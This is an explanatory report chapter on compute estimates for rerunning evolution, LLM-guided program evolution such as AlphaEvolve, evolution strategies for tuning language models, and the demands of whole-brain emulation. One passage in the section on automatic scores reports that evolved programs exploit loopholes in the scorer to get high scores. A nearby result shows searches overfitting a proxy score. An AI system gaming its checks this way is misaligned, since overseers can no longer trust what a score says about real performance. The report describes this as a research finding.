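The first two figures give 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP per second, and multiplying by the time gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Worms account for most of the total because large brains were rare for most of this history. Today's humans might contribute 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, almost as much as the worms, but early human populations were far smaller.

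Shulman and Bostrom had earlier estimated that the world's insects have 10²⁴ neurons, and raised the total to 10²⁵ to cover all other animals. They estimated that repeating a billion years of evolution in one year would take a machine running at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, because their simplest model needs about 1 FLOP per second for each neuron, and running 10²⁵ neurons at 10⁹ times real speed would therefore take 10³⁴ FLOP per second. A year at that speed comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is close to Cotra's figure. The most detailed model would take ten billion times as much.

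Both estimates leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Rerunning evolution would require this because a brain's activity depends on what it senses, and selection depends on what happens to the animal. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that the environment could take as little computation as a video game or as much as a detailed model of the whole planet. Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review from 2023, calculate that running this hardware for the whole period would add only 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹.

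But one copy of Minecraft could not hold 10²¹ animals. If a million animals shared each copy, the copies would together need 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP per second, 50 times as much as the animals' brains. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a simple artificial world might be better than a realistic one for evolving abstract reasoning, and that a short test might measure an animal's competence without simulating its whole life. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how simple the world could be.

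Cotra acknowledges other omissions, including evolution before true neurons. She also thinks the anchor is probably too high in other respects, and she estimated about a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 methods. She gave the anchor a weight of only 10% in her overall forecast.

### How long the gap would take to close

As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a single training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOP per second, that equals 50 seconds of evolution. The evolution anchor is about 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach the anchor in about 20 years.

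The same calculation works for other estimates that Ahuja and Schmidt discuss. One is the amount of computation that could run on the energy the Earth receives from the sun. Another, by a blogger called Meandering Moose, assigns one FLOP per second to every atom in ten billion people, then multiplies by a million to account for the rest of the living world.

| What the estimate counts | FLOP | Years to reach at fivefold growth |
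|---|---|---|
| The Earth's energy, used as efficiently as by a human body (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 19 |
| Animal nervous systems (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 20 |
| The Earth's energy, with deductions from the physical limit (Ege Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ | 26 |
| Animal nervous systems, with the largest correction for luck (Erdil) | 10⁴⁷ | 29 |
| Atoms (Meandering Moose) | 10⁶⁰ | 48 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 5 × 10¹⁹, but the dates differ by less than 30 years. A fixed growth rate makes even extremely large numbers seem reachable soon, so the result depends mainly on whether fivefold growth can last.

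This growth in computation can't last for 20 years on anything like present economics. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year, as it has for decades, spending has to grow 3.3-fold each year to supply the rest, or about 50-billion-fold over the whole period. A run that cost $100 million at the start would cost $5 quintillion at the end, which is tens of thousands of times the world's annual output. If spending stayed constant and prices fell at the same rate, closing the gap would take about 80 years.

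Better methods could shorten the wait. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the computation used for frontier training grew 3.6-fold a year and the efficiency of its use grew 3.0-fold a year. If both trends continued, they would close the gap in about 14 years. But the efficiency gains came from improvements to deep networks trained by gradient descent, and we have no reason to assume that evolutionary search would gain as much.

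The anchor is no more certain than the growth rate. Each of its factors is a rough guess, and their product estimates the computation evolution used, which may be much more than intelligence requires. The estimate may also be too low, if evolution would produce intelligence on only one of many planets. Erdil's correction for this luck ranges from none to a factor of a million, and he argues for none if all the abilities that matter arose within the last ten million years.

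### Whether the shortcuts still favour evolution

Natural selection favours reproduction, which intelligence often hinders. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning. Much of natural selection also acted on unrelated traits, such as defences against parasites. An engineer could start with simulated neurons instead of molecules, score intelligence directly and set tests of steadily increasing difficulty. Populations could be smaller too, since in nature their size depends on food and space. Shulman and Bostrom think such changes could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they can't say whether the number is 5, 10 or 25. Evolutionary search would remain far out of reach if it is 5, while somebody could already afford to run one if it is 25.

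Most of these ways to reduce computation would help gradient descent just as much. A neural network can also train in a simple artificial world that has clear scores and a graded series of tests and doesn't simulate molecules. Smaller populations would help only evolution, because gradient descent doesn't need a population.

Shulman and Bostrom also call evolution inefficient because it doesn't use patterns in which mutations help and which do harm. An engineer could record these patterns and make helpful changes more often. Backpropagation already does better for a network's weights, because it computes the slope for every weight at once. Improving evolution in this way for long enough would lead to something close to gradient descent.

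For networks trained by gradient methods, Cotra's median estimates were 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how much experience the network needs for each useful training signal. All three are below her evolution anchor, which she describes as suited to people who expect future training methods to be less efficient than gradient descent. The forecaster Marius Hobbhahn thought evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient that he would cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

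Results since AlexNet also make the anchor a poor guide to what trained networks can do. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, or a hundredth of a second of evolution at Cotra's rate. If evolution's efficiency were the right standard, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Its skill is good evidence that gradient descent can produce some complex abilities with far less computation than evolution used, though skill at one game is much less than general intelligence. A commenter on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* therefore goes too far in concluding that the anchor "completely fails to postdict the success of deep learning" and deserves no further consideration.

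Evolution still has an advantage over gradient descent where there is no useful gradient to follow. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far less than a list of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would require. Evolution therefore searched among compact instructions for growing a brain, and Cotra doubts that gradient descent could search such a space well. If AGI depends on finding a better learning rule or network architecture, evolution might find it when gradient descent could not.

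Evolving a neural network that learns would be different from evolving a finished intelligent program with genetic programming. A newborn human has few of an adult's abilities and acquires most of them over many years by changing the connections in its brain's neural network. The one known case of evolved general intelligence is therefore a precedent for evolving networks that learn, and only a distant one for evolving finished programs.

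## Evolution combined with neural networks

Researchers combine evolution with neural networks in two main ways. In one, an LLM writes new candidate programs for an evolutionary search, and an automatic score determines which are kept. In the other, evolution replaces backpropagation as the way to adjust a network's weights. Both take far less computation than rerunning natural evolution would. Both also rely heavily on deep learning, so neither is clearly a rival to it.

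### Language models as the source of mutations

Classical genetic programming makes random changes to programs, and most of these changes make the programs worse. An LLM has been trained on a lot of code, so the changes it proposes often make sense, and the resulting programs usually run.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, made this idea widely known. It evolved a single short function. Its best-known result concerned cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid that has three positions in each dimension and wraps around at the edges. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512. Such searches took an enormous number of attempts. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) puts another search at two million programs and $800 to $1,400 of computing.

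Its successor, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced, works on larger programs with far fewer attempts. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, list the main differences:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
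| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| LLM outputs per search | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a stronger LLM | None | Better results |

A run of AlphaEvolve goes as follows:

1. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and a scorer, which is code that runs any candidate and returns a number. The starting program is usually a naive solution, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026).
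2. The system draws some of the better programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, along with any advice from the user.
3. An LLM reads the prompt and writes a modified program.
4. The scorer runs the new program within a fixed time limit.
5. The database keeps the new program if it works and scores well, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The database also has to preserve variety, or it would soon contain only copies of one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two techniques for this. In an island model, several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best one in each category, so an unusual program competes only with others like it.

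In most of their work, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than asking it for the object directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. Calling an LLM is slow, but a single call could start a search through millions of candidates. Broad searches tended to do best early in a run, and specialised refinements did best later.

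### What AlphaEvolve has found

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. Smith describes AlphaEvolve's method as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm for this case in 56 years.

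The reduction in multiplications grows with matrix size, because a large matrix can be treated as a 4×4 matrix of blocks, and each block can be divided again. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five levels of blocks would use about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Extra additions and memory traffic could easily cancel out that gain on a real chip, so the result is more important for mathematics than for practical computing.

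Other results had direct uses. Google DeepMind reported that an evolved scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and that a faster version of one calculation cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says evolved algorithms now run across critical parts of the company's infrastructure. These are the company's claims about its own product, which it has offered to cloud customers in a private preview since December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

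AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are easier to check. According to Smith's summary, it equalled or beat the best known answer on about 75% of the more than 50 problems in its first tests, and set a new record on about 20%. In November 2025, Georgiev, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues reported on 67 problems, including failures. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

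Many of the improvements are small. One problem is to find a function whose overlap with a shifted mirror image of itself has the lowest possible peak, relative to the function's size. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve lowered the best known value from 1.50992 to 1.50316, an improvement of less than half a percent.

AlphaEvolve found a general formula for another problem, which is to make a Kakeya set, a set containing a line in every direction, as small as possible in a space with finitely many points. Georgiev and colleagues scored each program on spaces of many sizes at once, which favoured constructions that work in general. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction slightly smaller than the best known one. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved its size, and a third, AlphaProof, put the proof in a form a computer could check.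 In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody has had time to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

### The need for an automatic score

AlphaEvolve works only on problems for which a computer can evaluate the candidates. It also struggles when the score doesn't reward partial progress, just as genetic programming struggles with the parity problem. For the problem of arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have scored each arrangement by counting the touching pairs. But a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster, because it rose as the cylinders moved closer.

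Selection also favours any program that gets a high score by exploiting a mistake in the scorer. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere, a scorer may check it only at selected points, and so reward one that is negative between them. Georgiev and colleagues saw several such loopholes.

The researchers also found that AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert on the problem used it. In one experiment, it searched for small Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, and found only fairly large ones. The researchers then told it how small a set was known to exist, without explaining how to build it. AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the known size.

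Georgiev and colleagues took, on average, at most a few hours to prepare a problem. But the scientists in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Preparation is probably faster when a field already has an agreed measure of success, as mathematics does for many problems.

### Whether evolution or the language model does the work

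An LLM might do just as well without evolution if someone asked it for a solution thousands of times and kept the best one. Testing this requires comparing the evolutionary system with an LLM that makes the same number of attempts but never sees its earlier ones.

Assumpção and colleagues made such a comparison with CodeEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Their main test was to place 32 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. They compared the full system with a simpler form of evolution and with repeated prompting that used only the original problem and starting program. Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's score. With 26 circles, the simpler form of evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system.

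This is good evidence that evolution helps with circle packing, but the researchers were testing their own system and did only three runs of each version. The margins are also tiny. CodeEvolve's best sum for 32 circles was about 2.9396, 0.06% higher than AlphaEvolve's 2.9379.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) removed most of the evolutionary components. The system keeps only its best program rather than a database, asks an LLM for a complete replacement and accepts it only if the total score improves. For $27.72, it produced packings 2.4% to 5.4% better than the public records for ten numbers of circles between 101 and 114.

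The old records for larger numbers of circles were probably weak, so this result isn't strong evidence that a population is unnecessary. According to Sander's log, the simple starting program had already beaten all ten records before the LLM suggested any changes. Over the whole run, the total score on all 12 targets rose only from 59.39 to 59.98, about 1%, and $22.76 of the cost went on the last 0.02. Several groups had already worked on the other two targets, 26 and 32 circles, and there the system at best equalled the record. Sander also didn't compare the loop with repeated sampling, so the experiment doesn't measure how much even this simple form of selection added.

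The most detailed comparison comes from Smith, who originally asked whether an LLM could discover competitive algorithms by following the scientific method instead of evolutionary search. The LLM stated a hypothesis, predicted the score, wrote a program, and then explained any difference between the prediction and the result. The program had to find the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. Its score was the probability that its patterns rank a random binding sequence above a random decoy, so guessing would score 0.5. The resulting program scored 0.842 on 132 datasets, against 0.803 for a standard tool.

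Smith then tested which parts of the method mattered and reported in November 2026 that most did not. Smith ran ten versions of the system ten times each, with 15 attempts per run, and compared them with the best of 15 programs that the same LLM wrote independently of one another.

| Method | Score on the 15 test cases used for selection |
|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.79 |
| Best of 15 independent programs | 0.85 |
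| Minimal loop, with only the problem, the starting program and the last attempt | 0.89 |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent sampling. The full scientific method did worse than sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The minimal loop did better, which suggests that building on an earlier attempt helps even if the elaborate reasoning does not.

But this advantage disappeared on 53 real datasets not used for selection. The best program from the minimal loop scored 0.874, and the best independent program scored 0.876. Smith also ran three open-source evolutionary systems, including CodeEvolve, and their programs scored between 0.85 and 0.86. A modified version of CodeEvolve produced the best program, at 0.882, but two repeats didn't confirm that it was reliably better. Long searches could even reduce performance on the real data. In one run, it rose from 0.816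 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the score used for selection kept rising.

Smith concludes that these systems mostly sample, select and recombine what the LLM learned in training. The study covers one task and one LLM, so it can't establish this in general. Its findings may still be consistent with the circle-packing results, because the score in circle packing measures exactly what the researchers want, so every increase is a real improvement and a longer search can help. In Smith's task, the score was only a proxy for performance on other data, and a longer search increasingly fitted solutions to the peculiarities of the test cases.

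The choice of LLM also affects cost and results. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong LLM with a model that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On the overlap problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, at a few dollars in total. On the harder Nikodym problem, it never found the best constructions. Using both models improved some runs, perhaps because the weaker one added variety.

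LLM-driven evolution extends deep learning under the two-part definition, which requires a neural network and gradient-based training. The LLM meets both requirements and supplies the knowledge that makes the search efficient. To produce a rival to deep learning, a generally intelligent program without a neural network, the search would need an automatic score for general intelligence, and nobody has one. A collection of tests could substitute for one, but Smith's results show how a search can keep improving on such tests while getting worse at the real task.

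### Adjusting weights without backpropagation

Evolution strategies (ES) keep the neural network and replace the backward pass. The method makes many copies of the network, adds small random changes to the weights of each, and scores them all. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well:

new weights = θ + α × (R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_Nε_N) / N

Here θ is the list of current weights, and N is the number of copies. Each ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, scaled down by a small constant before the copy uses them. R is the copy's score, adjusted so that the scores of all copies have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. α sets the step size.

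The six-weight network used earlier to illustrate backpropagation can also illustrate this method. Its output was 1.5 when the correct answer was 2.5, so its error was 1. One copy has 0.01 added to all six weights, which lowers the error to about 0.91. A second copy has 0.01 subtracted from the two weights leading into unit A and added to the other four, which raises the error to about 1.16. The adjusted scores are +1 and −1. In the formula, the changes to A's two weights add up, while the changes to the other four cancel out. ES therefore raises A's two weights, as backpropagation did, but leaves the other four unchanged because these two trials provide no information about them.

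This lack of information is a much bigger problem in a large network. One way to measure it is the cosine of the angle between the ES update and the true gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. With k random perturbations of d weights, where k is much smaller than d, the cosine is roughly √(k/d), for the following reasons:

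- A small perturbation changes the score in proportion to how far it points along the gradient. Weighting each perturbation by its score therefore recovers the part of the gradient that lies in that direction.
- Random directions in a space with very many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. Adding up the recovered parts gives approximately the gradient's projection, or shadow, on the k directions tested.
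- The gradient's squared length is the sum of its squared parts along d perpendicular directions. A random direction captures 1/d of this on average, and k of them capture k/d.
- The projection is therefore √(k/d) times as long as the gradient, and this ratio is also the cosine of the angle between them.

With 30 perturbations of a billion weights, the cosine between the estimated direction and the gradient is √(30/10⁹), or about 0.00017. A small step in the estimated direction therefore improves the score only about 1/5,800 as much as an equally long step along the gradient. Raising the cosine to 0.1 would take ten million perturbations. Even if the gradient never changed, the sum of a thousand steps, each using 30 new perturbations, would have a cosine of only about 0.005 with the gradient.

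### Why a pretrained model is different

ES can tune an LLM with 30 perturbations per step, even though it should be hopeless on these figures. This is probably because, after pretraining, the score on a new task depends on far fewer than a billion directions in weight space. If only 300 directions affected the score, the cosine between the update and the gradient within those directions would be about 0.3. The rest of the update would hardly affect the score, provided the changes to the weights stayed small.

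Some earlier work supports this. In 2020 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues tuned a language model by adjusting only 200 numbers, each of which shifted all of the model's weights in a fixed random direction. On one task, this achieved 90% of the performance of tuning every weight. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that the speed of a method similar to ES depends on the smaller effective number of directions, not the total number of weights.

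The alternative to ES is also weaker here than in ordinary training. When a model learns to predict the next token, backpropagation can compute exactly how every weight affects the error. It can't do this when the model receives only one score for a complete answer. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which samples several answers and uses backpropagation to make the tokens in the better ones more likely. This also gives a noisy estimate of how to change the weights, because the score doesn't show which tokens helped.

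Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared ES with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. Earlier work had used populations of a thousand or more on networks with at most a few million weights, but Qiu and Gan's team used a population of 30 on models with up to eight billion. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by five of the seven models.

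| Model | Before tuning | PPO | Best GRPO result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES did best on all seven models. The researchers used the same ES settings throughout but tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model. ES also needs less memory, because it doesn't store anything for a backward pass. But Countdown is a single narrow puzzle. The search for reinforcement learning settings also covered only a small grid, so a more thorough search might have narrowed the gap.

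A later study from the same laboratory, *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), tested mathematics more broadly, tuning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. It measured solution coverage, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Coverage can differ a lot between models with similar accuracy. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has 50% coverage however many answers it gives. A model with a 40% chance of solving each problem has lower coverage with one answer, but reaches 64% with two and 98% with eight.

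Reinforcement learning tends to produce the first pattern, because it concentrates probability on answers that have already succeeded. Hayes and colleagues found that on a set of school-level problems, ES and reinforcement learning typically had equal coverage at about two answers, and ES had better coverage with more. For some models, reinforcement learning fell behind even the untuned model as the number of answers rose, but ES did not. On harder problems, ES also had better coverage than SimpleRL-Zoo and OatZero, two public sets of models tuned by reinforcement learning. This advantage matters when a computer can check the answers, because a user can then pick out the correct one. The results give much less reason to prefer ES when the first answer has to be right.

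### Larger populations and training from scratch

Graphics chips run large populations inefficiently in ordinary ES, because every copy of the network has different weights and the chip can't fetch a weight once for all of them. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes EGGROLL, a method that avoids most of this inefficiency by using simpler perturbations.

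For a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights, an ordinary perturbation needs about 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL can use a column of 4,096 random numbers and a row of 4,096 more, or 8,192 in total. The change to each weight is the product of one number from the column and one from the row. The resulting table of changes is called a rank-one matrix. Adding r of these matrices gives a perturbation of rank r, which needs r times as many random numbers. This structure lets the chip multiply the inputs of all the copies by the same original weights in one operation, then add a correction for each copy that takes little computation.

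With large populations and a billion weights, EGGROLL trained over a hundred times faster than ordinary ES, and at up to 91% of the speed of just running the model. Each perturbation is very restricted, but the final update averages thousands of them, so it can still change the table of weights in any direction. Sarkar and colleagues found the method competitive with GRPO for tuning language models on reasoning tasks. When they trained networks from scratch by trial and reward, it did as well as ordinary ES.

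They also trained a small language model from scratch using only 8-bit integers. This makes backpropagation difficult because rounding turns a smooth slope into a series of steps. The steps matter much less for ES because it uses only the scores. With populations of up to 1,048,576, the model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation with ordinary decimal numbers.

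This shows that ES can train a language model from random weights, but not that it does so better than backpropagation. The two networks had different designs, and the transformer used a basic form of gradient descent rather than the improved versions developers normally use for LLMs. Both results are also poor by current standards. Random guessing would give an error of 8 bits per byte, while Chinchilla's error is roughly 0.7 bits per byte, though on different text and assuming four bytes per token.

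The amount of computation is a further obstacle. An update with the largest population takes at least 1,048,576 forward passes, while backpropagation on the same batch of 16 examples takes the equivalent of about 48. Qiu and colleagues used just 30 copies, and this difference also fits the explanation based on effective directions, since a network with random weights still has almost everything to learn.

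Under the two-part definition, ES is an addition to deep learning when it tunes a pretrained LLM, and a rival training method when it trains a network from scratch. Even then, it often changes the network's weights in much the same way as gradient descent, but uses more computation. Sarkar and colleagues prove that for a broad class of problems, if the perturbations are small enough, the expected ES update approaches the gradient as networks grow. ES is therefore most useful for networks without a usable gradient, such as those built from integers or other discrete parts.

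## What copying a human brain would require

Gradient descent and evolution both search for the settings that make a network capable. Whole-brain emulation (WBE) would skip that search by measuring the settings of a brain that already works. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, describes the basic idea as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way.

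### What makes a copy an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain by its state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f:

x(t + 1) = f(input, x(t))

A model that produces the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs is a simulation. It is also an emulation if its internal states correspond to the brain's and change according to the same rule. Suppose a calculator multiplies by repeated addition. A program that looks up answers in a stored times table simulates the calculator for the problems in the table, but fails on any others. A program that reproduces the calculator's memory at every step emulates it, and also gets the other problems right because it performs the same additions.

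*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one, while an emulation would recall the memory or report having none.

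Even a good emulation would not match the original brain spike for spike, because circuits of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, which makes tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that the copy behave as the original might have, given the noise in any brain.

On the website that accompanies their report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, set out the minimum conditions for calling a model a brain emulation:

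- It includes nearly all the neurons. The website requires 95% for a "whole brain", while the full report requires 90%.
- Its connections follow an accurate connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses.
- It represents a variety of cell types.
- It models each neuron at least as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires.
- It runs on the timescale of the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons send.

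A model that meets these conditions may still be inaccurate. The website's list also leaves out plasticity, the changes in connections that let a brain learn, so a model could qualify without being able to learn.

Sandberg and Bostrom use "person emulation" to mean a copy of one particular mind. AGI would require less. A copy that lost the original's childhood memories but kept a skilled human's general abilities would be enough.

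### Eleven levels of detail

The definition of emulation doesn't specify how closely the model has to follow the biology. The 2008 roadmap lists eleven possible levels of detail. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes the details of the one before it.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
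| 3. Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Spikes, firing properties and the changing states of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
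| 8. States of protein complexes | The forms that groups of proteins take |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those groups are within each cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The minimum conditions of 2025 roughly match level 4. Most participants at the Oxford workshop expected a successful emulation to need a level between 4 and 6. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP per second, depending on the level.

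Copying a brain's workings is also a different task from matching its abilities. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which considers only the second task. In a summary for the funder Open Philanthropy, he says 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. A program could need so little because it can leave out whatever doesn't help with the task and do the rest in the way that best suits the chip. An emulation has to follow the brain's own method, however inefficient that is on a computer. Carlsmith's figure also assumes that somebody already has the right program, and finding one is the problem that deep learning and genetic programming try to solve.

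### Preserving and imaging the tissue

All current methods of mapping synapses destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, remove the brain and cut it into pieces. The images must be sharp enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres, which are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gaps at synapses, which are 20 to 30 nanometres wide. Researchers usually aim for voxels, the three-dimensional counterparts of pixels, that measure 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details closer than about 250 nanometres.

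Electron microscopes can image brain tissue in fine detail. In one approach, a machine cuts the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, and a beam of electrons passes through each slice. In another, an electron beam scans the tissue's surface, a blade or ion beam removes a thin layer, and the electron beam scans the newly exposed surface. Heavy metals such as osmium make the cell membranes stand out. The fastest machines use 91 electron beams at once and capture up to 200 million voxels per second, allowing for interruptions.

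A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, or 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels measuring 10 nanometres on each side. A machine imaging 200 million voxels per second would need about 190,000 years to image them all, so finishing in one year would take about 190,000 machines. At two bytes per voxel, the images would fill 2.4 zettabytes, about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold, so storage is a smaller problem than imaging time.

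Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can distinguish finer details. Technicians soak a section of brain in chemicals that form a gel, anchor the tissue's molecules to the gel, and add water to make it swell evenly. When the gel has expanded 16-fold in every direction, details that were 16 nanometres apart are about 250 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to separate them. A whole human brain expanded this much would occupy nearly 5,000 litres.

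Electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells but few of the molecules in them. The main advantage of expansion microscopy is that fluorescent antibodies can also mark particular proteins in the same tissue and show, for instance, whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. But the method is still slow. One recent system, LICONN, took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, a single microscope would need about 890,000 years to image a human brain. LICONN used a standard microscope, and faster ones exist, but nobody has yet combined their speed with the resolution required.

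### Tracing the neurons

Turning the images into a connectome requires working out which patches in successive images belong to the same neuron. A nerve fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometres thick. A program that lost track on average once in every 100,000 slices would make at least one mistake in 39% of such fibres. Some fibres are far longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

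Deep networks now do most of the tracing, so this rival to deep learning already depends on it. The networks sometimes break one neuron into pieces or join two together, and people have to correct these mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 40 hours to correct the nearby branches of one mouse neuron of a difficult type. At that rate, 86 billion human neurons would require 3.4 trillion hours, or 1.7 billion people working for a year. This overstates the work, since 69 billion of those neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are small and simple. According to a 2025 preprint, a system called PATHFINDER let people check neurons 84 times faster. Even that would leave about 20 million person-years of work, so a human connectome requires almost complete automation.

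Protein barcodes could make tracing mistakes less serious. Viruses carry genes into the brain that make each neuron produce its own random combination of marker proteins, which serves as its barcode. If two distant fragments have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, even if a slice between them is missing. With 25 markers, each present or absent, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible barcodes. Thousands of neurons in a human brain would share each one, but most of these would be far apart. Shared barcodes are harmful when the neurons also connect to each other. If each of 80 billion neurons has 4,000 partners, about 10 million neurons, or roughly one in 8,000, would have a partner with the same barcode.

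The virus must first reach the neurons, but one of the better viruses for injection into the blood reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells. Neurons must also be alive to make the proteins, so a person would have to receive the virus before death.

### What a scan would cost

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first connectome, a worm's, published in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Their summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects about $1 by 2030. The cost has fallen by an average of about 12% a year so far, and would have to fall by about 60% a year to meet that projection. Better automated tracing could cut the cost suddenly, but mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish.

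Estimates for a human brain vary enormously. Two of the figures below are rough estimates from a forum memo, whose author worked them out with an LLM's help. The others are calculated from published rates.

| Basis | Cost | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging by expansion, with faster microscopes | $4 billion | Forum memo |
| Imaging with electron microscopes | $100 billion | Forum memo |
| Buying and maintaining electron microscopes that last four years | $50 billion to $950 billion | Calculated from Zanichelli and colleagues |
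| Running electron microscopes at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour | $1.7 trillion to $8.3 trillion | Calculated from Zanichelli and colleagues |
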